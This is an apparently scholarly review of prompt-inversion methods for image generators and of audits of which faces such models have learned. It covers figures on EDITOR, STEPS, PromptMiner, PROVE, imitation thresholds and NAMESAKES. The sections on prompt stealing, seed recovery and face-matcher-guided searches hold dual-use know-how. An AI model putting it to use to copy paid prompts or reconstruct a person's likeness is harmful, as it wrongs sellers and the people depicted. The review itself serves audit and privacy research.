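Projection is a crude way to turn vectors into words, even when it is delayed. *EDITOR* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared optimised vectors with the vectors obtained by converting them to text and back. With projection to the nearest tokens, the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.167.

EDITOR starts with a sentence from an image-captioning model and passes it through the generator's text encoder. It then adjusts the encoder output so that the picture generated from one fixed starting noise matches the target pixel by pixel. Instead of projecting the optimised vectors, it uses a separate language model, trained on pairs of texts and their encoder outputs, to convert them into a sentence. A second model encodes that sentence, compares it with the optimised vectors and revises the wording several times. This raised the cosine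 similarity after conversion to 0.737.

On COCO, EDITOR's CLIP similarity was 0.796, only slightly above the 0.789 that Li and colleagues obtained with PH2P. The methods differed more in perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. It was 81 for EDITOR's prompts, 8,838 for PEZ's and 11,079 for PH2P's. PH2P may use more real words than PEZ, but by this measure its prompts are no closer to ordinary language.

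Much of EDITOR's success comes from the initial caption. Without it, CLIP similarity fell from 0.784 to 0.658 on a set of Flickr photographs. Optimisation also helped, improving on the initial captions' similarity by at least 5% on each dataset. These scores don't show how much of the optimised face survives conversion to text. The encoder output can hold details that no short sentence could express, and the language model will write a fluent sentence whether or not it can preserve them.

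### Searching over probabilities

*STEPS* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches only among real tokens. It estimates which combinations of tokens are likely to work, instead of refining a single prompt. The method samples some prompts, measures their losses, raises the probability of the more promising combinations and samples again.

*Tensor Learning Team* (Zhao, 2026), a research poster, gives a small example with the four words "hello", "you", "how" and "are". These words can form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 three-word prompts, so the probabilities fit in a cube with 64 cells, one for each prompt, such as "how are you". For longer prompts, the cube becomes a tensor, a table with one dimension for each word position. With a real vocabulary, this table is far too large to store.

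STEPS therefore stores a compressed version, known as a tensor train. It assigns a small matrix to each word at each position, and the entry for a whole prompt is the product of its words' matrices:

$$\mathcal{P}(i_1,i_2,\dots,i_d)=G_1(i_1)\,G_2(i_2)\cdots G_d(i_d)$$

The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is one number. If each position has $k$ possible words and the matrices are at most $R$ by $R$, storage grows as $dkR^2$ instead of $k^d$. With eight positions, 49,000 words and $R=10$, that is at most about 39 million numbers, compared with more than $10^{37}$ for the full table. The compression works only if the table has a fairly simple structure, with good prompts sharing patterns that the small matrices can represent.

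The evidence on how well STEPS performs is mixed. Qiu and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed existing methods, including when they used its prompts on other models. Li and colleagues found that it did worse than competing methods on photographs. On COCO it scored 0.687, compared with 0.745 for PEZ, and it had the lowest CLIP similarity of six methods on LAION and Flickr. Li and colleagues describe STEPS as working within a fixed query budget, meaning a set number of prompts it may test, and a different budget could explain part of the gap. They were also testing a competitor to their own method, and researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully. A fixed budget is useful in an audit because the auditor can report how many prompts a failed search tested.

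### Recovering the noise as well

Even the exact prompt would not reproduce a picture without the original starting noise. Liu and colleagues' Dual Inversion recovers both the prompt and the noise. Its prompt stage uses no gradients. A vision-language model describes the content, CLIP selects style terms from a prepared list, and a language model combines the description and style terms into candidate prompts. The method keeps the candidate with the highest CLIP similarity to the image.

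The second stage runs a deterministic sampler backwards. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise in the latent without any prompt, and the sampler uses that prediction to move to a noisier latent. After enough steps, this produces a starting noise from which the model can closely reconstruct the picture.

Dual Inversion scored far higher than the prompt-only methods on COCO, as the following table shows. The scores are CLIP similarities between the target images and images generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

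| Method | Test by Mahajan and colleagues | Test by Li and colleagues | Test by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.72 | 0.745 | 0.725 |
| PH2P | 0.77 | 0.789 | 0.791 |
| STEPS | not tested | 0.687 | not tested |
| EDITOR | not tested | 0.796 | not tested |
| Dual Inversion (prompt and noise) | not tested | not tested | 0.906 |

PH2P outperformed PEZ on COCO in all three tests, but its advantage is less certain for AI-generated pictures. On DiffusionDB, a collection of users' prompts and the images generated from them, Li and colleagues found PEZ ahead by 0.766 to 0.742, while Liu and colleagues found PH2P ahead by 0.763 to 0.720.

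Dual Inversion's score of 0.906 is not comparable with the scores above it, because the recovered noise already contains much of the target picture. Liu and colleagues tested the prompt and the noise separately on DiffusionDB. The prompt alone gave a CLIP similarity of 0.807, the noise alone 0.739, and both together 0.928. They also measured structural similarity, which compares local patterns of pixels and equals 1 for identical images. The noise alone scored 0.680, higher than the 0.643 for both together and about twice the 0.334 for the prompt alone.

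This is useful for image editing because a user can keep the noise and change a word to replace a corgi with a pig in the same pose. It is a weaker test of what a model has learned about a person because, as in any latent inversion, the recovered noise can carry the likeness. Only images generated from the prompt alone, starting from fresh noise, are evidence of whether words can produce the likeness.

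### Why the prompts drift from natural language

The losses used in PEZ and PH2P do not reward grammar. Each position can take whichever token lowers the error, and words such as "the" and "with" use up positions that could hold more information about the picture. Wen and colleagues found that PEZ sometimes chose emojis, apparently because one emoji could convey both an object and a colour scheme. In Williams and colleagues' test, GCG's prompt for a picture of a goblin included the single token "criticalrole", which is the name of a web series about playing Dungeons & Dragons and brought in a whole range of fantasy creatures.

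Projection adds to the problem, because it selects the nearest vocabulary entry for each position separately, without checking whether neighbouring entries belong together.

Starting from a fluent caption does not prevent the drift. When Li and colleagues started PEZ from a caption, the perplexity of its prompts fell from 15,663 to 2,953, still far above the 103 for EDITOR on the same pictures. For PH2P, the caption lowered perplexity only from 9,164 to 7,350. Both methods replaced the caption's words with less natural combinations during the search, and starting from the caption barely changed how similar the pictures were.

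Another option is to add fluency to the objective. AutoDAN, also adapted from attacks on language models, builds a prompt one token at a time and can favour next tokens to which a language model assigns a high probability. For the goblin, it produced a phrase beginning "character from Magic Treefolk depicting Green Elf head". The fluency requirement made the prompt readable but also introduced a plausible title that does not appear to exist. Williams and colleagues knew of no work called Magic Treefolk.

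### Why a recovered prompt may not be the original

Many prompts can produce similar pictures, and a picture does not preserve everything in its prompt. The goblin's original prompt named three artists, and none of the seven methods in the comparison recovered any of them. If an artist's name had little visible effect, no search could recover it from the image.

A prompt with a higher CLIP score is not necessarily closer to the original. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the gradient methods found prompts with higher CLIP similarity to the target images than the original prompts had. Yet PEZ's prompts were less similar in meaning to the originals than captions from BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, with a text similarity of 0.346 compared with 0.397. Once a search has passed the original prompt's CLIP score, raising the score further can lead it away from that prompt.

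Tests on photographs can make prompt recovery look more successful than it is. A photograph has no original prompt, so researchers using COCO compare the recovered text with captions that people wrote afterwards. This gives EDITOR an advantage, since it starts from a caption. Its BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, was 0.908 on COCO, compared with 0.819 for PEZ. On DiffusionDB, where the reference texts are the prompts people used to generate the images, the gap was smaller, with EDITOR at 0.823 and PEZ at 0.803.

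Personal names in recovered prompts need careful interpretation. GCG's prompt for the goblin included "donny" and "cohen", and PH2P's prompt for a surfing picture began with "toby". These tokens may have lowered the loss slightly through some association, or the search may have kept them because they didn't raise it. If a search on someone's portrait returns a name, an auditor can prompt the model with the name alone, using fresh noise, to see whether the same face appears.

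## Recovering words by describing and searching

Several methods find a prompt for a photograph by describing it, as a person probably would. They start from text written by a captioning or language model, then use CLIP or images from the generator to choose between wordings. None of them needs the generator's gradients, so they can also target commercial services that return only images.

### Captions and guided sentences

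The simplest option is to caption the image with a model such as BLIP. Its captions are readable but mostly name the objects and leave out lighting, style and composition. CLIP Interrogator adds to the caption from a bank of about 100,000 artist names, art movements and other stock phrases, choosing those that best match the image according to CLIP. *Visually Guided Decoding* (Kim, Bae et al., 2025) points out that CLIP Interrogator cannot add an artist or object that is missing from the bank.

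Their own method, VGD, has a language model write the prompt while CLIP steers it towards the image. They begin with Bayes' theorem, for an image $I$ and a text $T$:

$$P(I\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid I)\,P(I)}{P(T)}$$

$P(I)$ is the same for every prompt. A search that maximises the left-hand side therefore favours texts with a low $P(T)$, meaning improbable ones. This offers another explanation for the odd strings that PEZ and PH2P produce. VGD counteracts it by rewarding probable text:

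$$\hat T=\arg\max_T\;P_{\text{CLIP}}(I\mid T)\,P_{\text{LLM}}(T)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$, set to 0.67, controls how heavily fluency is weighted. CLIP replaces the generator because running a full diffusion process for every candidate word would take too long.

VGD starts with the vocabulary entry that best matches the image according to CLIP, then builds the prompt from left to right. At each step, the language model proposes ten likely next tokens for each of ten partial prompts, and VGD keeps the ten highest-scoring of the 100 resulting prompts. It stops when longer prompts no longer improve the score or when it reaches a length limit.

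Kim and colleagues tested each component of VGD on Lexica, a collection of AI-generated art with its prompts. Removing the language model raised image similarity from 0.735 to 0.768 but lowered similarity in meaning to the original prompts from 0.801 to 0.751. Removing CLIP lowered image similarity to 0.487. With a version of CLIP that did not match Stable Diffusion 2.1's text encoder, image similarity was 0.655 or 0.626, so VGD works best when the user knows which encoder the generator uses.

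VGD did less well on the celebrity portraits in CelebA, where its best version scored 0.546 for image similarity and PEZ scored 0.622. These figures come from VGD's developers, but they contradict the developers' claim that VGD with the vision-language model LLaVA had the best image similarity on all four of their datasets. PEZ may have been helped by its ability to choose any token that CLIP associates with a face, including fragments of names.

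### Searching with the generator's pictures

PromptMiner and PromptEvolver generate pictures from candidate prompts and compare those pictures with the target. They must be able to submit many prompts to the generator, but they don't need access to its internals.

*PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. A captioning model writes a prompt one token at a time, and a small trainable component adjusts its choices. The generator then makes an image from the finished prompt, and the reward is the CLIP similarity between that image and the target.

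A single reward at the end gives little guidance about individual words. PromptMiner therefore adds a reward after each token:

$$r'_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the partial prompt together with the target image, $\Phi$ is proportional to the CLIP similarity between the two, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A token that brings the text closer to the image usually receives an immediate reward, which speeds up learning. These extra rewards cancel out over a whole prompt, so they don't change which prompt is best.

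This stage mainly recovers the subject. In the next stage, a vision-language model rewrites the subject or adds details about composition, lighting and medium. PromptMiner generates an image from each new version of the prompt and keeps the most successful versions for further changes. About 100 images per stage gave most of the benefit.

For scenes that FLUX.1-dev had generated from COCO captions, PromptMiner reached a CLIP similarity of 0.958, compared with 0.923 for a description by OpenAI's GPT-4o. This test favoured PromptMiner because its search maximised CLIP similarity and used the same generator that had made the targets. Li and colleagues also tested 50 DiffusionDB images whose generators they did not know. PromptMiner still led on CLIP similarity, with 0.863 against 0.803 for CLIP Interrogator, but its wording was only about as close to the original prompts as GPT-4o's, with text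 similarities of 0.545 and 0.544.

Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEvolver*, use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the better members of a population. Their population consists of whole sentences, and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, does the writing:

1. Qwen3-VL looks at the target and writes ten prompts of about 50 words, each stressing different details.
2. The program picks two prompts at random and takes the higher-scoring one as a parent. It chooses the other parent in the same way.
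3. Qwen3-VL combines the parents into a new prompt. It keeps the details they share and checks the target image where they disagree.
4. In one case out of ten, Qwen3-VL compares the new prompt with the target again and makes one to three corrections.
5. The generator draws three pictures from the new prompt. Their average similarity to the target becomes the prompt's score.
6. After producing ten new prompts, the program keeps the best ten of the old and new ones combined.

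Five rounds of steps 2 to 6 bring the total to 60 prompts and up to 180 pictures. In one example, the first description of a skip lorry gave its make, colour and company name. The evolved prompt added the number plate and the recycling logos.

To measure what evolution contributes, Buchnick and colleagues compared it with a baseline in which Qwen3-VL wrote 60 prompts at once and the best was kept. The evolved prompts had higher CLIP similarity than the baseline, with 0.83 against 0.79 on COCO and 0.69 against 0.64 on CelebA. On DreamSim, a measure designed to agree with human judgements, the same evolved prompts did slightly worse, with 0.75 against 0.76 on both datasets.

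The advantage also nearly disappeared on other generators. The search used FLUX.2-klein, a small FLUX.2 model. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo generated images from the COCO prompts, the evolved prompts and the baseline both scored 0.77. With SDXL-Turbo, the evolved prompts scored 0.76 and the baseline 0.75. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from fitting the prompts to one generator rather than from describing the picture more accurately.

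In 956 comparisons, 94 volunteers preferred the picture from the evolved prompt 54.5% of the time. On CelebA they preferred it in only 43.8% of 192 comparisons, a shortfall that could be due to chance. Buchnick and colleagues suggest that a single description already covers a simple portrait well. Or the search may have improved the clothing or background while the volunteers were looking at the face. When an older Qwen model wrote the prompts, evolution did not improve the CelebA results on any of the four similarity measures.

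### Building a prompt from checked claims

A vision-language model's description sometimes includes things that are not in the picture. PROVE (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) is designed to remove such errors before they reach the prompt. It does not use the generator during the search.

PROVE begins by asking a vision-language model for a caption and a list of every visible object. An object detector then looks for the objects named in either text and draws a box around each one it finds. PROVE crops each box at full resolution, with some surrounding context, and asks the vision-language model to describe it. An object missing from both the caption and the list gets no box and no description.

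Next, PROVE splits each description into short claims, such as "dark brown wooden" for the nightstand, and checks them with CLIP. For a cropped image $x$, a claim $c$ and an object label $\ell$, it calculates

$$E(c)=\text{sim}(x,\;c\text{ with }\ell)-\text{sim}(x,\;\ell)$$

and keeps the claim if $E(c)\ge-0.03$. The threshold is below zero because CLIP responds mainly to the object's name, so adding even a true detail often lowers the similarity. The same tolerance lets through a false detail that lowers it by less than 0.03. If every claim about an object fails, PROVE keeps only the label.

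PROVE calculates counts and positions from the boxes because CLIP is poor at counting and at spatial relations. These facts skip the CLIP check, so a detector's mistake can end up in the prompt. One published prompt describes a bedroom with a ceiling fan and then mentions "two fans" in it. Finally, fixed rules combine the caption, the checked claims and the spatial facts into one text. By design, PROVE does not name artists.

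Mallick and colleagues compared PROVE with seven other methods on 100 images each from COCO, Flickr30K and Lexica. The COCO and Flickr30K targets were real photographs, while the Lexica targets were images generated from the original prompts. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then generated images from every recovered prompt twice. The table gives the DINO similarity between these images and the targets, measured as the cosine similarity of vectors from a network trained on images without captions.

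| Method | COCO, FLUX | COCO, SD 3.5 | Flickr30K, FLUX | Flickr30K, SD 3.5 | Lexica, FLUX | Lexica, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROVE | 0.660 | 0.615 | 0.610 | 0.593 | 0.741 | 0.611 |
| Plain vision-language description | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.573 | 0.587 | 0.621 | 0.627 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.520 | 0.505 | 0.466 | 0.437 | 0.607 | 0.587 |
| PromptMiner | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.518 | 0.490 | 0.742 | 0.596 |
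| BLIP caption | 0.426 | 0.480 | 0.382 | 0.401 | 0.535 | 0.480 |
| STEPS | 0.359 | 0.419 | 0.341 | 0.410 | 0.540 | 0.515 |
| VGD | 0.357 | 0.402 | 0.378 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.420 |
| PH2P | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.137 | 0.101 |

With FLUX, PROVE clearly beat a plain description on all three datasets. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, it led only slightly on the photographs, by 0.006 on Flickr30K, and scored lower than the plain description on Lexica, at 0.611 against 0.627. On Lexica with FLUX, PromptMiner had a higher CLIP score than PROVE, at 0.890 against 0.853. The two were practically level on DINO and tied on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference.

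PromptMiner may have benefited from searching with the same generator that produced the Lexica target images. When one generator produced the targets and the other produced images from the recovered prompts, PROVE had higher DINO similarity than PromptMiner whichever generator produced the targets (0.645 to 0.593 and 0.641 to 0.615).

The older methods' low scores do not show that gradient search is useless. Mahajan and colleagues built PH2P for Stable Diffusion 1, whose only text encoder is CLIP. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also use T5, so tokens that worked with the older model may work poorly with them. VGD and STEPS were also tested on generators their developers had not used.

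This mismatch may not fully explain PH2P's results. In the PromptMiner tests, PH2P had a CLIP similarity of only 0.673 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 in three earlier tests on COCO photographs. The PromptMiner tests used generated versions of COCO scenes, and the settings may also have differed.

### Prompt stealing

Security researchers call the same task prompt stealing when the prompt is secret. On marketplaces such as PromptBase, sellers display sample pictures and charge for the prompts that produced them. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, cite an estimate that the top 50 sellers sold about 45,000 prompts over nine months in 2022, for roughly $187,000.

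That estimate comes from the 2024 PromptStealer paper. PromptStealer divides a prompt into a subject and a set of style terms. A fine-tuned captioning model supplies the subject, and a classifier predicts which style terms from a fixed list apply. The method is fast once trained, but it requires a large labelled dataset and may need retraining when the generator changes. PromptMiner also separates subject from style, but it runs a new search for each image instead of training on labelled prompts.

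Searches that compare pictures face another difficulty because the starting noise also affects the result. Mächtle and colleagues took 1,000 prompts and changed either one style term or the seed, the number from which a program produces the noise. The median LPIPS difference was about 0.7 when they changed the seed and 0.4 when they changed the style term. A search can therefore reject the right style because its test picture started from different noise.

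The original seed is often recoverable. Several popular programs generate noise with a PyTorch routine that uses only 32 bits of the seed, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. A tool called SeedSnitch generates the noise for each possible seed and compares it with the latent of the finished picture. Enough of the original noise pattern survives for the correct seed to stand out. On images from the sharing site CivitAI, SeedSnitch recovered about 95% of the seeds, taking 140 minutes for each. Using the recovered seed in a genetic search for style terms improved LPIPS by 8% to 11% over earlier methods.

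An ordinary photograph has no seed, so this technique cannot help invert a portrait taken with a camera. The finding still matters for portraits because it shows how unreliable a comparison based on one picture per prompt can be. PromptEvolver averages over three pictures and PROVE over two, which reduces the problem, but chance can still have a considerable effect in any single case.

Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt and Circumstances*, asked 230 participants to infer the prompts behind AI-generated pictures between December 2023 and March 2024. The researchers generated 50 pictures from each participant's prompt and 200 from the original prompt, then tested whether the two sets differed in their similarity scores. They counted an attempt as successful when the test found no significant difference.

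The success rate was about 7% with CLIP and between 10% and 23% with LPIPS. Participants often identified the subject but struggled with the style. Using GPT-4 to merge their prompts with CLIP Interrogator's did not help, and on the set with simpler prompts it lowered the LPIPS success rate from 22.9% to 18.6%. These rates may be too high, because failing to detect a difference between two prompts does not prove that they are equivalent.

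Trinh and colleagues conclude that prompts are fairly resistant to this kind of copying. Their result is compatible with PromptMiner's high scores, because matching one picture is easier than matching the range of pictures a prompt can produce. The same distinction applies to a person's likeness, which has to stay recognizable when the scene changes.

Altering a picture before publishing it gives limited protection. In the PROVE tests on COCO with FLUX, a visible text watermark lowered DINO similarity from 0.660 to 0.566. Changes designed to mislead CLIP without being noticeable to people lowered it only to 0.654.

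### How much of a face words can carry

None of the main evaluations of VGD, PromptMiner, PromptEvolver or PROVE uses a face matcher. VGD and PromptEvolver were tested on CelebA portraits, but only with general measures of image similarity, which don't show whether the faces match. These measures also ranked methods differently. In the PromptEvolver tests on these portraits, the best of Qwen3-VL's 60 descriptions had a CLIP similarity of 0.64, below CLIP Interrogator's 0.68, but scored higher on a BLIP-based measure, at 0.79 to CLIP Interrogator's 0.72.

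The closest test comes from forensic work. *IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns a witness's description, a rough sketch and a very low-resolution camera image into a picture of a suspect. A vision-language model simulated the witness by describing photographs using a template that covers age, sex, ethnicity, face shape, notable marks, hair, eyes, eyebrows, mouth, nose and ears.

As a baseline, the generator PixArt-α generated faces from the text alone, and AdaFace then searched a database for the closest match to each one. The table compares this baseline with versions that received more information. The two figures in each cell are for CelebA celebrity portraits and FFHQ portraits.

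| Information given to the generator | Closest match was the right person (%) | Average AdaFace similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.044 / 0.038 |
| Description and low-resolution image | 1.3 / 1.3 | 0.084 / 0.084 |
| Description and sketch | 33.7 / 25.5 | 0.228 / 0.223 |
| Description, low-resolution image and sketch | 48.7 / 40.4 | 0.272 / 0.268 |

Liu and colleagues set AdaFace's threshold for the same person at about 0.385, so the average face drawn from a description was far from a match. The descriptions still carried a little information. If the search covered all 5,054 people in the CelebA set, a random guess would be right about 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the descriptions. Age, sex and ethnicity could account for much of that difference by reducing the number of likely candidates.

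These figures probably understate what words can achieve. PixArt-α is an older model, and it generated the faces without any search for better wording. The prompts for the initial pictures also seem to have included only the general part of each description, up to face shape and notable marks, leaving out the details of the eyes, nose and mouth.

The description mattered more when the generator also had a sketch. Replacing it with "The photo of a face" while keeping the sketch and low-resolution image cut the success rate on CelebA from 48.7% to 13.7%. But the system had trained with proper descriptions, so the unfamiliar kind of prompt may have caused part of the drop.

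The main obstacle is describing a face precisely enough for the generator to draw it, rather than the length of the prompt. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits of information, and 50 well-chosen words can hold far more. PromptEvolver could include the lorry's number plate in its prompt because letters and digits define it exactly, but ordinary language has no such notation for the shape of a face. "Almond-shaped eyes" and "a narrow nose" fit millions of people, and the generator fills in the rest differently for each starting noise.

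Descriptions also tend to miss unusual details, which may be the most useful for recognising somebody. In one of PromptEvolver's failures, the target image showed a man with his bow tie undone. No prompt in the search mentioned this, and the generator drew the tie fastened. Buchnick and colleagues suspect that current models are biased towards the more common state of an object.

PromptEvolver accepts any similarity measure, so a researcher could replace CLIP with a face matcher and search for words that bring the generated face closer to the target. IdentiFace used similar feedback in a simulation. It edited the face region by region and discarded edits that lowered AdaFace similarity without producing a match. This raised the success rate on CelebA from 48.7% to 72.0%. The edits also relied on the sketch and low-resolution image, so the gain cannot be credited to words alone.

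A search guided by a face matcher would also find some matches by luck. To show that the final prompt describes the person, a researcher would have to test it with new noise samples and with photographs not used in the search.

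## Whose face a model has learned

Prompting a model with a person's name and comparing the images with a photograph of that person takes a few minutes and does not require access to the model's weights. Prompt inversion is worth the extra effort only if it finds faces that the model does not generate when prompted with a name.

### How many photographs a model needs

A name can lead to a face only if the model has trained on enough pictures of that person. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, set out to estimate how many, and revised their figures in *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025). They call this number the imitation threshold. The direct way to measure it would be to train a series of models with different numbers of pictures of the same person, which they estimate could cost $10 million. They instead took existing models with public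 training data and compared people who appear in that data more or less often. One set contained 400 celebrities and the other 400 politicians. The procedure had four steps:

1. They searched the training captions for each person's name and downloaded up to 100,000 of the pictures. A face matcher then compared these with up to ten reference photographs from a web search, and they counted only the pictures that matched.
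2. They generated 1,000 pictures of each person, using five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X" and 200 seeds per prompt.
3. They scored each person by the average face-match score between the generated pictures and the ten training pictures most similar to them.
4. They sorted the people by number of training pictures and ran a change-point algorithm, which finds where the average of a sequence shifts. The first such point is the threshold.

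The face check in step 1 matters because only about 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a person showed that person. Step 3 uses ten training pictures because a model may learn only one version of a face. Samuel L. Jackson's training pictures vary in age, hair and beard, but the generated ones all showed him middle-aged and bald, with little or no beard.

| Model | Training data | Celebrities (2025) | Politicians (2025) | Celebrities (2024) | Politicians (2024) |
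|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 | not tested | not tested |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B, English captions | 399 | 284 | 364 | 234 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B, English captions | 371 | 302 | 364 | 234 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 | 385 | 527 | 369 |

The later figures are averages over 1,000 random subsets of the people, which probably explains most of the difference between the versions. The estimates vary considerably between subsets. For celebrities on Stable Diffusion 1.1, Verma and colleagues report 399 with a standard error of 3 in one place and 399 ± 85 in another. The 3 appears to describe the precision of the average, and the 85 the spread between subsets.

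Fifteen people also rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of whom were above the threshold. Their ratings rose with the face-match scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85. In 82.5% of cases, a celebrity's position above or below the threshold matched people's judgment of whether there was a resemblance.

### What the threshold assumes

Verma and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models cannot imitate anyone who appears fewer than 200 times in the training data. That would be a useful guarantee for private individuals, but they inferred it from a pattern across hundreds of people, which may not hold for each person. The conclusion also depends on three assumptions, which they tested in the later version of the paper.

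One assumption is that two people with the same number of pictures are interchangeable. Among celebrities whose counts differed by fewer than ten, the average difference in score was only 0.0007. But positive and negative differences cancel out in this average, so it could be close to zero even if the individual scores varied widely.

They also assume that only the number of pictures explains the rise in scores. To test this, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten politicians who became prominent after its release. At 250 pictures, the average score reached 0.26, the typical value for politicians above the threshold. That count is close to the 234 pictures they had estimated for the model without fine-tuning.

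The scores rose gradually, from 0.07 with 50 pictures to 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250 and 0.31 with 500, so the number of pictures a model needs to learn a face depends on which score counts as success. The politician's 250 pictures were also part of a fine-tuning set of 10,000, whereas in the original training they would have been among 2.3 billion.

Pictures that show a person alone may count for more than others, contrary to the remaining assumption that every picture contributes equally. The researchers explain politicians' lower thresholds by noting that they had about twice as many such pictures. Cacee Cobb was above the threshold with 706 pictures, but only six showed her alone, and the model drew her poorly. Fine-tuning on 20 different random samples of 400 pictures gave similar scores, but random samples that large could score alike even if individual pictures contributed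 unequally.

The counts are uncertain because they depend on names in captions. The researchers first found only 172 pictures of Thandiwe Newton, whose score of 0.26 made her seem an exception to the threshold. They then found 12,177 more under "Thandie Newton", a spelling the model's text encoder treats as nearly the same.

Pictures with no name in the caption are harder to find. The researchers searched 100,000 random training images for ten celebrities and found 120 matching faces, of which only six had the celebrity's name in the caption. They consider the error small because the missed pictures were at most 0.051% of the sample for any one celebrity, but those pictures were 114 of the 120 matches. Some of the matches may have been false, and the caption check may have missed names. Based on the study's count, about 16 captions in a sample of this size should have included Donald Trump's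 name, but the check found none.

### Telling a learned face from an invented one

When the training data is secret, an auditor can use the test that Alper and colleagues developed. Their NAMESAKES dataset contains 1,269 public figures from English Wikipedia, chosen to range from global celebrities to people whose pages hardly anyone visits. Each entry has a photograph, a count of page views and an altered name as a negative control. They made the altered name by replacing each part with the most similarly spelled name that starts with the same letter, so "Diana Ross" became "Dyana Rossi".

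They generated four pictures for each real and altered name with the prompt "a picture of the person" followed by the name. ArcFace encoded every face as a vector of length 1. They used two measures that do not use the real photograph to predict reference similarity, the average face-match score between that photograph and the four generated faces.

The first measure, dispersion, describes how much the generated faces differ from one another. If $e_1,\dots,e_k$ are the face vectors and $\bar e$ is their average, then

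$$\delta=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2=1-\lVert\bar e\rVert^2$$

The second equality holds because every $e_i$ has length 1. For four faces with an average pairwise cosine similarity of $c$, the squared length of $\bar e$ is $(4+12c)/16$, which gives

$$\delta=0.75\,(1-c)$$

The dispersion is 0.30 if the model draws nearly the same person each time ($c$ = 0.6) and 0.675 if it draws four rather different people ($c$ = 0.1). For altered names, dispersion averaged 0.58 on SDXL-Base, which corresponds to a pairwise similarity of about 0.23.

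The other measure, centroid similarity, compares a name's average face with those of other names:

$$s_{\text{cen}}=\max_{\hat e'}\;\hat e\cdot\hat e'$$

Here $\hat e$ is the name's average face vector, rescaled to length 1, and $\hat e'$ ranges over the average faces of the other names. Models tend to generate much the same generic face for unfamiliar names with similar associations, so a high value suggests that the model has invented the face.

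Alper and colleagues combined the two measures in a linear regression for each model and tested it on people whose data were not used to fit it. They also trained a classifier to separate real names from altered ones. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen altered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Variance in reference similarity explained by dispersion alone | Explained by both measures | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
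|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 55% | 58% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 29% | 44% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 22% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 14% | 33% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The AUC was lower for less famous people, as it should be in a good test. If a model has never learned what an obscure person looks like, the real name should give similar results to an altered one. For the least famous tenth, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, close to chance.

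Dispersion works less well on the other three models, probably because they produce less varied pictures in general. SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell are distilled models, trained to imitate a slower model in fewer steps, which tends to reduce variety. If a model draws almost the same stranger every time, dispersion will be low even though the model has not learned the person's face. Centroid similarity can help here by showing that other names lead to the same stranger.

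The odd spellings of the altered names used as controls may account for a small part of the separation. On SDXL-Base, faces generated from these names varied slightly more than faces generated from random combinations of real first names and surnames, with a dispersion of 0.58 against 0.55.

The test needs no photograph of the person in question, but fitting the regression required photographs of other people, separately for each model. An auditor would have to repeat the fitting to predict reference similarity for a new model. Separating real from altered names requires only a list of names. Generating four pictures for a name took between a few seconds and a few minutes on one graphics card, while one PH2P inversion takes hours.

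Alper and colleagues advise against relying on the test alone to judge any individual. Even on SDXL-Base, it leaves 42% of the variation in reference similarity unexplained, although some of that is noise in the face-match scores. Shared names also cause difficulty, since "Michael Jordan" could mean the basketball player or the machine-learning researcher.

### When the face matcher and people disagree

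A face matcher can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Verma and colleagues began with FaceNet, an older face-recognition network, and found that it was poor at telling apart people from certain demographic groups. This caused large differences in imitation scores between groups, so they switched to an ArcFace model, which they found worked well across groups.

Alper and colleagues also used ArcFace but found large differences when they compared its scores with human judgements. For each of 100 celebrities, balanced by demographic group, they collected nine ratings of how closely a picture from SDXL-Base resembled the real person. The table gives the correlation between the ratings and reference similarity.

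| Group | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.56 |
| White | 0.74 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.72 |
| Black | 0.44 |
| Asian | 0.36 |
| Men | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.47 |

The racial groups were small, so these figures are imprecise. With 25 people in a group, a correlation of 0.36 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.66. Factors other than the matcher may also have contributed to the differences. People often find it harder to compare faces from groups they see less often, and the researchers did not record the raters' backgrounds. If SDXL had learned fewer of the Asian celebrities, their scores would cover a narrower range, which tends to lower a correlation.

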